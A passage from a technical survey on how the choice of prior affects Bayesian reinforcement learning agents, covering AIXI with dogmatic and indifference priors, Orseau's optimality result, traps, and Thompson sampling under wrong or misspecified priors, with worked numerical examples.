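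Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It is the Bayesian agent that uses the universal prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so, like the universal mixture, it serves as a standard of comparison. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that loss bounds like those for prediction "can hold for no active agent" and uses weaker standards instead.

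### A prior that keeps the agent on one policy

Leike and Hutter show how much damage a universal prior can do. They start with any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, and define an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure, $\nu$ pays zero forever. The new prior, which they call dogmatic, produces the mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

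The new mixture is still universal, because every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior permits.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\pi$ always presses the left of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.11 per step, as the original mixture predicts. The right button would give 1.

| | Copying environment $\nu$ | Original mixture $\xi$ | New mixture $\xi'$ |
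|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.5 | 0.05 | |
| Weight while the agent follows $\pi$ | 0.909 | 0.091 | |
| Estimated value of following $\pi$ | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Highest possible estimate for departing | 0 | 1 | 0.091 |

The agent presses left because 0.11 is more than 0.091. $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to the percept that follows each press, so the weights in the second row never change. The agent's beliefs about the left button are accurate, but it loses 0.89 of reward per step forever, or 890 over 1,000 steps.

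As a prior for prediction, $\xi'$ is harmless, because whatever the actions, its total loss is at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, more than that of $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\xi'$ loses 0.86 bits more than $\xi$ because of the unassigned weight. If the agent pressed the right button once and received a reward, $\xi'$ would lose another 3.46 bits, and the weight of $\nu$ would fall to zero. That single press would correct the agent's belief, but the agent has no reason to make it given what it currently believes.

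With a smaller $\varepsilon$, a lower expected reward is enough to keep the agent on its current policy, and log loss increases only slightly. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the prior adds at most 11 bits to a predictor's log loss, and the agent stays with any policy from which it expects a reward above 0.001. Each additional bit roughly halves this threshold.

The agent does abandon the policy if it becomes bad enough. If the left button's reward fell to 0.05, the agent would eventually learn this, and it would try the right button if the expected value of doing so under the original mixture were above 0.55. The theorem therefore covers only policies whose expected value stays above $\varepsilon$.

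That still includes some very poor policies. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right averages 1/3 per step. With a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter note that it does learn the sequence if it cares only about the next reward. Such an agent soon recognizes the steps at which the policy is about to guess wrong, and guessing the other way at those steps can't lower its next reward. An agent that looks further ahead would expect to lose the policy's later rewards by doing so.

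The construction works for any Bayesian agent whose class contains suitable copying environments and whose prior weights we may choose freely. The class need not contain all computable environments. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent choosing any option with a positive expected reward.

### Making every action look equally good

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior leaves an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps with no preference between actions. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1. The universal machine behind this prior reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. At each step where the mask has a 1, the machine switches the agent's action to the other one before passing it to the original machine.

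Because all $2^m$ masks have equal weight, the agent learns nothing about the mask's future bits from the past. Whichever action it chooses next, it expects the environment to receive each of the two actions with probability 1/2. Every policy therefore has the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule its designer chose.

The indifference prior is much further from the original than the dogmatic prior is. Every program becomes $m$ bits longer, so for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the basic bound allows a predictor to lose another 1,000 bits. The machine also has to change with the lifetime, because if we extend the lifetime without changing the machine, the later actions aren't scrambled and the agent can have preferences again.

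Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds an example in which the prior does not change. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, runs only programs that it can prove never overestimate their own value. Leike describes a universal machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside its normal work, and outputs an impossibly high value estimate if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and does not change the machine's outputs. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any program and has nothing to run.

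### Imitating any computable policy

For any computable policy $\pi$, we can choose a prior that makes AIXI do almost as well, or as badly, as $\pi$ in every environment. Under the 1% discount above, rewards after the first 459 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight. So if the prior makes AIXI follow $\pi$ for 459 steps, AIXI's value will be within 0.01 of $\pi$'s.

There are finitely many histories of that length, and the original mixture gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them. We choose $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values and use the dogmatic prior. This $\varepsilon$ may be extremely small, because it must be below the value of $\pi$ even after a long run of zero rewards. Imitating a policy this way can therefore require a far larger change to the prior than the 4.3 bits in the two-button example. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the match is exact, and every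 computable policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, ignoring what the policy would do after histories that its own actions could not produce.

### Intelligence measured with a prior

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

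where all values are taken at the start. AIXI maximizes the right-hand side, so it has the highest possible score when the measure and the agent use the same prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and says that the universal prior is not an arbitrary choice because it has a mathematical motivation from first principles.

This description of the optimality result is correct, but every Bayesian agent is optimal on average under its own prior, including one with a dogmatic prior. The first principles favour short programs but don't specify which machine should run them. Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking of agents. For any version of AIXI that always starts with the same action, we can add an environment that gives reward 0 forever after this action and 1 forever after any other. If this environment gets a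 weight of 0.999 and the old mixture gets 0.001, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.001 under the new mixture, while the best agent scores at least 0.999. For a predictor, the same change adds at most ten bits to its total loss.

Changing AIXI's prior while keeping the measure fixed can bring its score as close as we like to the minimum. Every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum when measured under some universal prior.

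A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard uses no weights. Hutter proved that AIXI meets it, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy does too. If a rival does better than our policy in some environment, the two must take different actions after some shared history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes our policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate our policy. The argument assumes nothing about our policy, so it applies even to very bad ones.

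### Why a better prior is not enough

Even with a sensible prior, AIXI may never find the best policy. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment of the class. In 2010, Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can fail to be asymptotically optimal, whatever prior the designer fixes in advance.

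Leike's thesis gives a short proof using an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second starts a detour that gives no reward and then returns the agent to the start. A detour begun at step $t$ lasts until at most $1/t$ of the discounted future remains. With the 1% discount, a detour lasts 459 steps if it begins at step 100 and 688 steps if it begins at step 1,000.

Suppose the agent took such detours forever. At the start of each detour, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$, which goes to zero. Its estimate of this value would also go to zero, because a Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy. But this environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$, and the agent could get a value of $1/2$ there by staying. The agent's estimate for the best policy is therefore always at least $w/2$, a contradiction.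 So the agent stops exploring at some step $t_0$.

A second environment is identical to the first up to $t_0$, but from then on the second action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent keeps taking the first action, receives the 1/2 it expected, and never learns that the second action is better. It loses half the available reward forever, although the prior gave the second environment positive weight too. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

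If the true environment has a positive prior probability, AIXI's predictions eventually become accurate for the course of action it takes. Orseau's theorem shows that its behaviour need not become optimal, though *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still states that it does.

A dogmatic prior can keep an agent from ever experimenting. In Orseau's case, by contrast, the agent may explore for a long time, and its decision to stop may be reasonable given the evidence. Whether stopping counts as a failure depends on what the agent could have lost by exploring further, and in some environments that loss would be permanent.

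### Traps are a different problem

An agent must choose between two doors. Behind one, it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it receives 0. It has no information about which door is which, and it can't go back after choosing. The table gives its expected regret after $n$ steps, compared with an agent that knows the right door.

| Choice | The left door is bad | The right door is bad |
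|---|---|---|
| Left | $n$ | 0 |
| Right | 0 | $n$ |
| Toss a fair coin | $n/2$ | $n/2$ |

For every policy, the two regrets add up to $n$, so at least one of them is $n/2$ or more. Therefore no prior, nor any other method of choosing actions, keeps regret small in both versions. A prior that favours the correct door would help, but someone would have to know which door that was to choose it.

Bad priors can also do harm where there are no traps, such as in environments with finitely many states where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to every state. If the agent's discounting gives it a fixed horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep it following one policy. With the 1% discount, a belief that any departure from that policy leads to 10,000 steps without reward has practically the same effect as a belief that it leads to zero reward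 forever.

Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent whose prior covers only environments of this kind becomes asymptotically optimal if its horizon keeps growing. As the horizon grows, exploring everything again takes a shrinking share of the time the agent cares about, whatever has happened before. The guarantee holds for every prior that gives positive weight to each environment in the class, but only because none of these environments has traps.

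The class of all computable environments contains both traps and hidden opportunities, so it is hard to say when caution is a mistake. For example, the agent with the two buttons might know that the left one gives a reward of 0.11, and that pressing the right one leads either to a reward of 1 per step or to zero reward forever.

| Policy | Regret per step if the right button pays 1 | Regret per step if it is a trap |
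|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 0.89 | 0 |
| Press right | 0 | 0.11 |
| Press right with probability 0.89, otherwise always left | 0.098 | 0.098 |

Pressing left is the better decision if the probability of a trap is above 0.89. The dogmatic prior puts that probability at 0.909 or higher, so the agent's decision is correct given its beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong and it never had any evidence for them. Someone who cared only about the worst case would choose the last row and usually take the risk.

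Asymptotic optimality pushes an agent towards such risks, because any untested action might be the best one. Leike's thesis points out that even an agent caught in a trap meets the standard, since all its remaining actions are equally bad and any of them is therefore optimal. In an environment with traps, it may be more sensible for an agent not to be asymptotically optimal.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses this caution deliberately. Its agent's prior is so broad that the agent can never rule out that an event it hasn't yet seen will bring the lowest possible reward, $-L$, from then on. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/1000 to this happening if it presses the right button, which otherwise gives a reward of 1. With $L = 1000$, the estimated value of pressing it is $0.999 - 1 = -0.001$, so the agent stays on the left. The designer has chosen to give up some reward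 for protection against unfamiliar disasters, whereas a dogmatic prior makes the same trade without anyone having decided that it is worthwhile.

### Would anyone choose such a prior?

One can object that nobody would build a universal machine around one policy and a threat, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. But ruling out such machines in general requires a criterion for which machines are natural, and researchers have been looking for one since the 1960s.

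One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. This works against the indifference prior when the agent's lifetime is long, because the imitation takes about $m$ bits. It does much less against the dogmatic prior. Imitating the original machine takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and a program for the other direction mainly needs to specify the two machines' common core, the policy $\pi$, and the number $\varepsilon$. A policy such as "always press left" has a very short description. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

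In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine by letting all universal machines imitate one another at random. Unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, so the process should rarely visit them, and how often it visited each machine in the long run would give that machine a natural weight. Müller proved that no such long-run distribution exists for the set of all machines. He argues that the reason for this failure suggests every other attempt to eliminate dependence on the choice of machine must fail too, although restricting the set of machines may remove some of it.

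Researchers could also agree on one language, but they haven't. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reviews the attempts. In 1965, Andrey Kolmogorov doubted that any choice could avoid being arbitrary, but he expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin proposed a specific construction in 1977 and hoped to reduce the difference to several tens of bits. John Tromp later designed a very compact language, but one of the theory's basic inequalities still has a constant of 1,876 bits in that language. Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate, from the size of old programming-language interpreters, that the constants between ordinary languages are 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

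The dogmatic prior's 4.3 bits are much smaller than these numbers. Agreeing to accept any machine within Levin's several tens of bits of a standard one would not by itself exclude dogmatic priors. Stricter definitions of a universal machine don't narrow the choice either. Bauwens and colleagues prove that, for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, the stricter and looser usual definitions produce exactly the same set of complexity functions.

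Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights for the machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, places a prior on universal machines and mixes their predictions. He proves that this yields exactly the mixtures that single universal machines already yield. His predictor has the advantage that it can learn the weights from a collection of sequences. But data from an agent that follows $\pi$ cannot distinguish two machines that differ only in what they predict after the agent departs from $\pi$, so the data would not correct a dogmatic prior.

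According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual way to deal with the problem is to rely only on statements that hold for every universal machine. This works well for prediction, where changing the machine changes the total loss by at most a constant. But very few such statements can be made about AIXI. We can still say that it learns to predict the results of its own actions, but not that it does better than an agent that does nothing.

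### How likely the bad case is

The best argument for calling these priors contrived is that they are unbalanced. In an ordinary programming language, a program that gives reward 0 after the agent departs from $\pi$ is about as long as one that gives reward 1, so the two possibilities should have similar weights, and an untried action should look neither hopeless nor perfect. Leike and Hutter's machine is designed to break this balance. Legg and Joel Veness have proposed requiring a form of balance, with a symmetric universal prior under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2.

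Suppose we require the prior to stay the same when we replace every reward $r$ by $1-r$. In the two-button example, the copying environment would then need a mirror image that gives a reward of 1 after a departure, and the agent would leave a policy that yields only 0.11.

But a dogmatic prior can satisfy this kind of symmetry too. Suppose that after a departure, the copying environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's average reward was above 1/2, 1 forever if it was below 1/2, and 1/2 forever if it was equal. This environment is its own mirror image as long as the mixture it copies is symmetric. An agent that has averaged 0.6 per step would then value any departure at no more than 0.091, so it would keep its current policy even if another policy gave a reward of 1 per step. In this construction, symmetry prevents the agent from settling for 0.11 but still lets it settle for 0.6.

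The reply is persuasive that such a prior is unlikely to arise by accident, since an ordinary programming language has no obvious reason to favour a threat against one particular policy. But it is not a proof, and nobody has found a general condition that admits a reasonable set of universal priors and guarantees that AIXI behaves well with all of them. Orseau's result would still hold even if somebody found the natural machine, because it applies to every fixed prior.

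*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that objective optimality and convergence are difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed across a wide range of environments. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions. They prove that when several such agents interact and each agent's class contains the truth, each agent's policy comes close to being the best response to its own beliefs. As with AIXI, this standard is relative to the agent's beliefs. Additional exploration can remove some of the dependence on the prior, but it also leads the agent into more traps.

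The designer of an agent for a small class of environments doesn't have to wait for a natural machine. They can group environments that make the same predictions under the policy the agent is likely to settle on. As long as the agent follows that policy, the relative weights within each group stay as the designer set them. If those weights alone make every other policy look worse, the designer should have a reason for them that doesn't depend on the agent's future experience.

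## Measuring the cost of a wrong prior in bandit problems

In the bandit problems considered here, an agent chooses among the same options in every round, and each option has a fixed average reward that the agent does not know. For example, a news site might show each visitor one of ten articles and record whether the visitor clicks on it, which gives no information about the other nine. The agent's choices don't change the options, so there are no traps. A wrong prior can still keep the agent from trying the better options, and bandit problems are simple enough to calculate how much reward the agent loses as a result.

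### Thompson sampling

Most of the results concern a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. In each round, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and picks the option that would be best if that model were true. The probability of picking an option therefore equals the posterior probability that the option is best. The agent then updates its weights on the models by Bayes' rule.

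With Thompson sampling, a dogmatic prior can't rule out an action completely. In the two-button example, the agent would still press the right button about once in eleven rounds. But if the prior gives an action a very small chance of being best, the agent may wait a long time before trying it.

### Regret on one problem and regret on average

We can measure regret on one fixed problem by comparing the agent's expected reward over $T$ rounds with that of always picking the best option. Or we can average this regret over problems, weighting each by its prior probability.

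Regret averaged over the prior can be small while the regret on one problem is large. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved that with $K$ options and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret of Thompson sampling over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{KTE/2}$, where $E$ is the entropy, in nats, of the prior distribution over which option is best. If there are two options and the prior gives the first a 1% chance of being best, $E$ is 0.056 and the average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 24. If the first option is in fact the best, this bound allows a regret of up to 24/0.01, or about 2,400. A prior that puts all its probability on one model has an average regret of zero, even if that model is wrong.

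Average regret is the right measure if problems arrive with the frequencies the prior assumes. To see the effect of a prior that is wrong about a particular problem, we need the regret on that problem.

### How regret depends on the weight of the true model

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, determined this dependence for two options and two models, one of which is true. Let $p$ be the prior weight of the true model. In the worst case, regret on the true problem is of order

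$$\sqrt{T/p} \ \text{ for a poor prior}, \qquad \sqrt{(1-p)T} \ \text{ for a good one.}$$

The upper bounds, but not the lower bounds, assume that the probabilities the two models give to a reward never differ by more than a fixed factor $s$.

The table below gives the orders for $T = 10{,}000$, omitting constants. The last two columns are limits on the regret in the problems Liu and Li use for their lower bounds.

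| Prior weight of the truth | Order of the worst regret | Regret in the hard problem, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 350 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

The orders show how regret changes with $p$ and $T$, but they don't estimate its size. The upper bound for a poor prior has an explicit constant of $1490s$, which would put the bound above a million for 10,000 rounds, although regret cannot exceed 10,000 over that many rounds.

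In the hard problem for $p = 0.01$, the first option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 under both models. The second option, which is better, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.535 under the true model and 0.465 under the rival. At first the agent picks the second option in only one round out of 100, and the other 99 rounds provide no evidence about which model is true. Each trial of the second option provides about 0.0145 bits of evidence on average, and the true model starts 6.6 bits behind, so the agent would need about 460 trials to make the two models equally probable. At the initial rate, 10,000 rounds include only about 100 such trials, so the rounds often end before the agent has enough evidence.

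The basic bound implies that a predictor that saw both options' rewards in every round would lose at most 6.6 bits because of this prior. Halving the prior weight of the truth would add at most one bit to this loss, but would multiply the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling by about 1.4.

The proof of the upper bound tracks $1/p_t$, where $p_t$ is the weight of the true model after $t$ rounds. After each reward, Bayes' rule multiplies $1/p_t$ by the ratio of the reward's probability under the mixture to its probability under the true model. When the true model produces the rewards, this ratio averages 1, whichever option the agent picks. The expected value of $1/p_t$ therefore stays constant, and by Ville's inequality the true model's weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its initial value.

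Liu and Li then follow the weight until it either rises by half or falls below a lower threshold. They set the threshold so that the expected regret while waiting and the expected regret from a fall are both of order $\sqrt{T/p}$. After a rise, the argument starts again from $1.5p$, where the bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1.5}$. The bounds for all the stages therefore add up to a constant multiple of the first.

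The hard problem depends on $T$, because the gap between the options shrinks as the run gets longer. If we fix the problem and the prior and let the run continue, regret per round goes to zero. A prior can therefore look harmless in a theorem about long runs and still cause high regret in every run anyone carries out.

With more than two models, the lower bounds still hold for some problems, but a small $p$ need not mean high regret. Suppose there are ten options, each with 100 possible average rewards, and a uniform prior over all combinations. The true combination has a prior weight $p$ of $10^{-20}$, so $\sqrt{T/p}$ is a trillion when $T$ is 10,000 rounds. Yet Thompson sampling does well with uniform priors on such problems, because many other combinations lead to the same choices as the true one. As with prediction, we should look at the total weight of the models that would lead to good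 choices.

It is an open question whether some other algorithm depends less on $p$. Liu and Li conjecture that none does with two options and two models. They find that EXP4, a standard algorithm that does not use Bayes' rule, has the same dependence up to logarithmic factors.

### A prior that is slightly wrong

Now suppose that problems do arrive at random, from a distribution $P$, while the agent uses a slightly different prior $P'$. Bandit papers call such a prior misspecified. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the two, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of problems. Let $B$ be the reward range, meaning the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two options in the same problem. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved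 that over $H$ rounds, the expected total reward of Thompson sampling with $P'$ differs from that with $P$ by at most

$$2H^2 \varepsilon B$$

The bound holds for any number of options and any shape of prior. It comes from comparing two agents, one with each prior, facing the same problem.

1. As long as their histories are the same, we can coordinate their random draws so that they pick different options only with a probability equal to the distance between their choice probabilities. This is at most the distance between their posteriors, because each agent's choice depends on a single draw.
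2. Averaged over the histories that occur under $P$, the distance between the posteriors is at most $2\varepsilon$. The priors differ by $\varepsilon$, so the joint distributions of problem and history also differ by $\varepsilon$. Comparing the two posteriors on the same histories adds at most another $\varepsilon$.
3. Over $H$ rounds, the probability that the agents ever choose differently is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$. If they do, one can fall behind the other by at most $B$ in each of $H$ rounds.

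The total loss cannot exceed $HB$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2H)$. This means the prior must be within 0.05 of the right one for ten rounds, and within 0.0005 for 1,000 rounds.

For long runs with few options, another argument gives a better bound. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* starts from the fact that regret per round lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Averaging it over $P$ instead of $P'$ can therefore raise it by at most $\varepsilon$. On problems drawn from $P'$, the agent's prior is correct, so its average regret per round is at most $\sqrt{K \ln K/(2H)}$. Its regret on problems drawn from $P$ is therefore at most

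$$\sqrt{\frac{KH\ln K}{2}} + \varepsilon H$$

This also limits how much the agent loses by using the wrong prior, since an agent with the right prior cannot do better than always picking the best option. The table compares the two bounds for a problem with two options, where $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $B = 1$.

| Rounds | Largest possible loss | $2H^2\varepsilon B$ | Bound through average regret |
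|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 93 |

The second bound is useless when there are far more options than rounds, and the worst-case loss then grows with the square of the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is close to $H^2\varepsilon/2$, a quarter of their upper bound. An agent would lose this much if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ in every round of making a mistake that loses one unit of reward in each remaining round.

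Part of the loss in these cases comes from Thompson sampling rather than the prior. An agent that could compute the policy with the highest expected total reward under $P'$ would lose at most $2H\varepsilon B$ compared with the best policy for $P$, because changing the distribution of problems changes any policy's expected regret by at most $H\varepsilon B$. This bound grows only linearly with the horizon, but finding that policy usually takes too much computation.

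If a method's choice probabilities change by at most $n$ times the change in the posterior, the first bound still holds but is $n$ times as large. A version of Thompson sampling that draws $k$ models and picks the option with the highest reward in any of them has $n = k$. Methods that look one step ahead by simulation can have an $n$ in the thousands. Some methods have no finite $n$. For example, if an agent picks a particular option whenever its prior gives that option any chance of being best, the slightest change in the prior can reverse its behaviour.

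### Learning the prior from earlier problems

An agent that faces many short problems of the same kind can use the early ones to estimate the prior for the later ones. Researchers call this meta-learning. For example, a news site may have only a few chances to recommend something before a visitor leaves, but it has many visitors to learn from.

Simchowitz and colleagues calculate how many problems the agent needs in order to estimate the prior to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For options whose success rates vary independently according to Beta distributions, a standard family for unknown probabilities, the number is of order

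$$\frac{K^2 \ln(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If the average rewards follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated, the number of problems needed is of order $(K^4 + K^3\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, with constants that depend on the true prior. If the horizon doubles, keeping the same bound on total loss requires reducing $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of its value, which takes 16 times as many problems.

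One experiment compared four versions of Thompson sampling on problems with six options and ten rounds each. The options formed two groups of three, with strongly correlated rewards within each group. One version had the correct prior, one had a fixed wrong prior under which all the options were independent and alike, and two learned their priors. Of these two learners, one estimated only each option's average reward, and the other also estimated the correlations. Over 100 runs, both soon outperformed the version with the fixed wrong prior. After 5,000 problems spent exploring, the learner that estimated the correlations did about as well on later problems as the version with the correct prior. The other learner's performance levelled off much lower because it could not use one option's reward to judge the rest of its group.

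The theory gives a far larger number of problems. For six options, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula for correlated rewards gives about 78 million, times the unknown constant. The published learning curves do somewhat overstate the learners' performance, because each point uses the exploration length that worked best for that point, which nobody would know in advance.

### A risky option that goes untried

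The risky-option example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* shows the effect of a much worse prior. A safe option gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. A risky option gives a reward of 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and in reality these two cases are equally likely. The agent's prior assigns the 3/4 case a probability of only $1/T^2$.

With one option of each kind and 1,000 rounds, the agent tries the risky option only if it draws the model in which that option is good, which has a probability of one in a million per round. The safe option's rewards carry no information about the risky one, so this probability doesn't change until the agent tries the risky option. The chance that it ever does is at most one in 1,000. If the risky option is good, the agent loses a quarter of a unit per round, or about 250 in total. Averaged over good and bad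 cases, it loses about 0.125 per round, and this does not fall as $T$ grows.

The agent could correct the belief with very little exploration. Each success with the risky option triples the odds that it is good, and each failure divides them by three. If the option is good, about 25 trials are enough on average to overcome odds of a million to one against it. If it is bad, the agent would lose about six units of reward over those trials.

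The loss per round stays constant only because the prior gets worse as the horizon grows. If we fixed the weight at one in a million and let the run continue, the agent would first try the risky option after about a million rounds on average and would eventually learn the truth.

A very low prior weight on an option is useful when it is correct. If the prior correctly gives an option less than a $1/T$ chance of being best, the agent is expected to pick it less than once in a run of $T$ rounds. Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 visitors, and a prior based on the headlines correctly puts all but 20 articles below this threshold. The paper's bound on regret per visitor then falls from 0.59 to 0.18. The designer has to decide how sure to be before ruling an option out, because the agent will then collect hardly any data that could show the decision was wrong.

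### When both models are wrong

So far, one of the agent's models has been true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what Thompson sampling does with two options when neither of its two models need be true. The rewards in their main example have normal noise with a variance of 1, and the agent knows this. Let $g_i$ be the true average reward of option $i$, and let $\nu_i$ and $\gamma_i$ be the averages that models $\nu$ and $\gamma$ predict. Each time the agent picks option $i$, the logarithm of the odds in favour of $\nu$ changes on average by

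$$\Delta_i = (\nu_i - \gamma_i)\left(g_i - \frac{\nu_i + \gamma_i}{2}\right)$$

The evidence from an option thus favours whichever model's prediction is closer to the true average.

If both models recommend the same option, which Dai and colleagues call the agreement case, the agent always picks it. The agent has no regret if that option is the better one, and otherwise it loses the whole difference between the options in every round. The prior weights affect which model the agent believes but not which option it picks.

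If the models disagree, three cases are possible. Suppose $\nu$ predicts an average reward of 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and $\gamma$ predicts the reverse. The first option is then best under $\nu$ and the second under $\gamma$. Both models start with a weight of 1/2.

| True averages | $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ | Case | Long-run behaviour | Long-run regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
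| 0.7 and −0.7 | 1.4, 1.4 | Uniform dominance | Settles on the first option | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 1.2, −0.4 | Self-confirming | Settles on one option, usually the first | 0 or 0.4 |
| −0.2 and −0.6 | −0.4, 1.2 | Self-defeating | Never settles | 0.1 |

Under uniform dominance, both options provide evidence for the same model, so the agent ends up believing it from any starting weights above zero. But that model can still predict a higher average for the worse option. If the true averages are 0.5 and 0.6, a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.5 is nearly right and will beat one that predicts −1 and 3. The agent then chooses the worse option and loses 0.1 per round forever. The paper's summary for two options lists zero regret for uniform dominance, which holds only if the winning model predicts a higher average for the better option.

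In the self-confirming case, each model gains support when the agent chooses the option that is best under that model. Both options in the example pay more than zero, so whichever one the agent tries looks better than the rival model predicted. The average evidence raises the weight of $\nu$ when it is above 1/4 and lowers it when it is below. Starting from equal weights, about three runs in four settle on the better option, while the rest settle permanently on the worse one after an unlucky start.

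In the self-defeating case, acting on either model lowers the agent's belief in it, because both options yield less than zero and the favoured option always does worse than expected. The agent's beliefs therefore keep shifting between the models however much data it collects. We can still work out how often it picks each option, because the evidence for the two models must balance in the long run. It balances when the agent picks the first option 75% of the time, since $0.75 \times (-0.4) + 0.25 \times 1.2 = 0$. In the other 25% of rounds, the agent picks the worse option and loses 0.4, which averages to 0.1 per round overall.

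Dai and colleagues simulated these cases and an agreement case 300 times each, for 500 rounds per run, and the beliefs matched the theory's predictions.

Changing the prior weights affects long-run behaviour only in the self-confirming case, where a larger weight on the model that leads to better choices makes a good outcome more likely. In the other cases, any positive weights on the two models lead to the same long-run behaviour, and improving it requires different models or a different way of choosing. The basic bound on log loss still holds when the agent keeps choosing badly. With equal weights, the agent's total log loss on the rewards it receives is at most one bit more than either model's.

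Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose its two models predict sales of $12-q$ and $8-q$ at price $q$, so revenue is highest at a price of 6 under the first model and 4 under the second. If true sales are $15-2q$, customers are more sensitive to price than in either model. At a price of 6 the firm sells 3 units, which is closer to the second model's prediction of 2 than to the first model's 6. At a price of 4 it sells 7, which is closer to the first model's 8 than to the second model's 4. So the firm keeps switching, charges each price half the time, and earns 23 per period on average instead of the 28 it would earn by always charging 4. An analyst who saw only the changing prices might conclude that demand was unstable.

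If customers are less sensitive to price than the models assume, the firm may get stuck on one price instead. If true sales at price $q$ are $7.5-0.5q$, sales at each price are closer to the prediction of the model that recommends that price than to the other model's. The firm earns 27 per period at a price of 6 and 22 at a price of 4, but if both models start with equal weights, it has an even chance of settling on 4.

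With more than two models, the agent may discard some and keep switching among the rest. As the number of models grows, the agent becomes unlikely to keep switching among all of them forever. If the directions of the evidence are random and symmetric, the probability that the evidence can balance across all $M$ models is $2^{1-M}$, or one in 512 for ten models.

To find out which case applies, a designer needs to know which model better predicts each option's average reward. The agent may not collect enough data on both options to show this, but a separate trial can. In the self-defeating example, the evidence switches from favoring one model to favoring the other when the first option's average reward crosses zero. About 100 rounds with that option would put its estimated average of −0.2 two standard errors below zero.

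## Protecting an acting agent from its own prior

An agent may never correct a bad prior, because its own actions determine what evidence it receives. Its designer can make it explore more than is optimal under the prior, let it ask someone trustworthy, or replace the prior with a set of environments and have it plan for the worst of them. The following small problem shows that these remedies protect against different mistakes.

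An agent has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 0.5 at every press, and the right one's reward is unknown. The third column gives the change in value from pressing right once and then doing whatever is best, using the same 1% discount as before.

| Environment | What the right button does | Change in value | Fearful prior | Hopeful prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Pays 1 at every press | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
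| Dud | Pays 0 and does nothing else | −0.005 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
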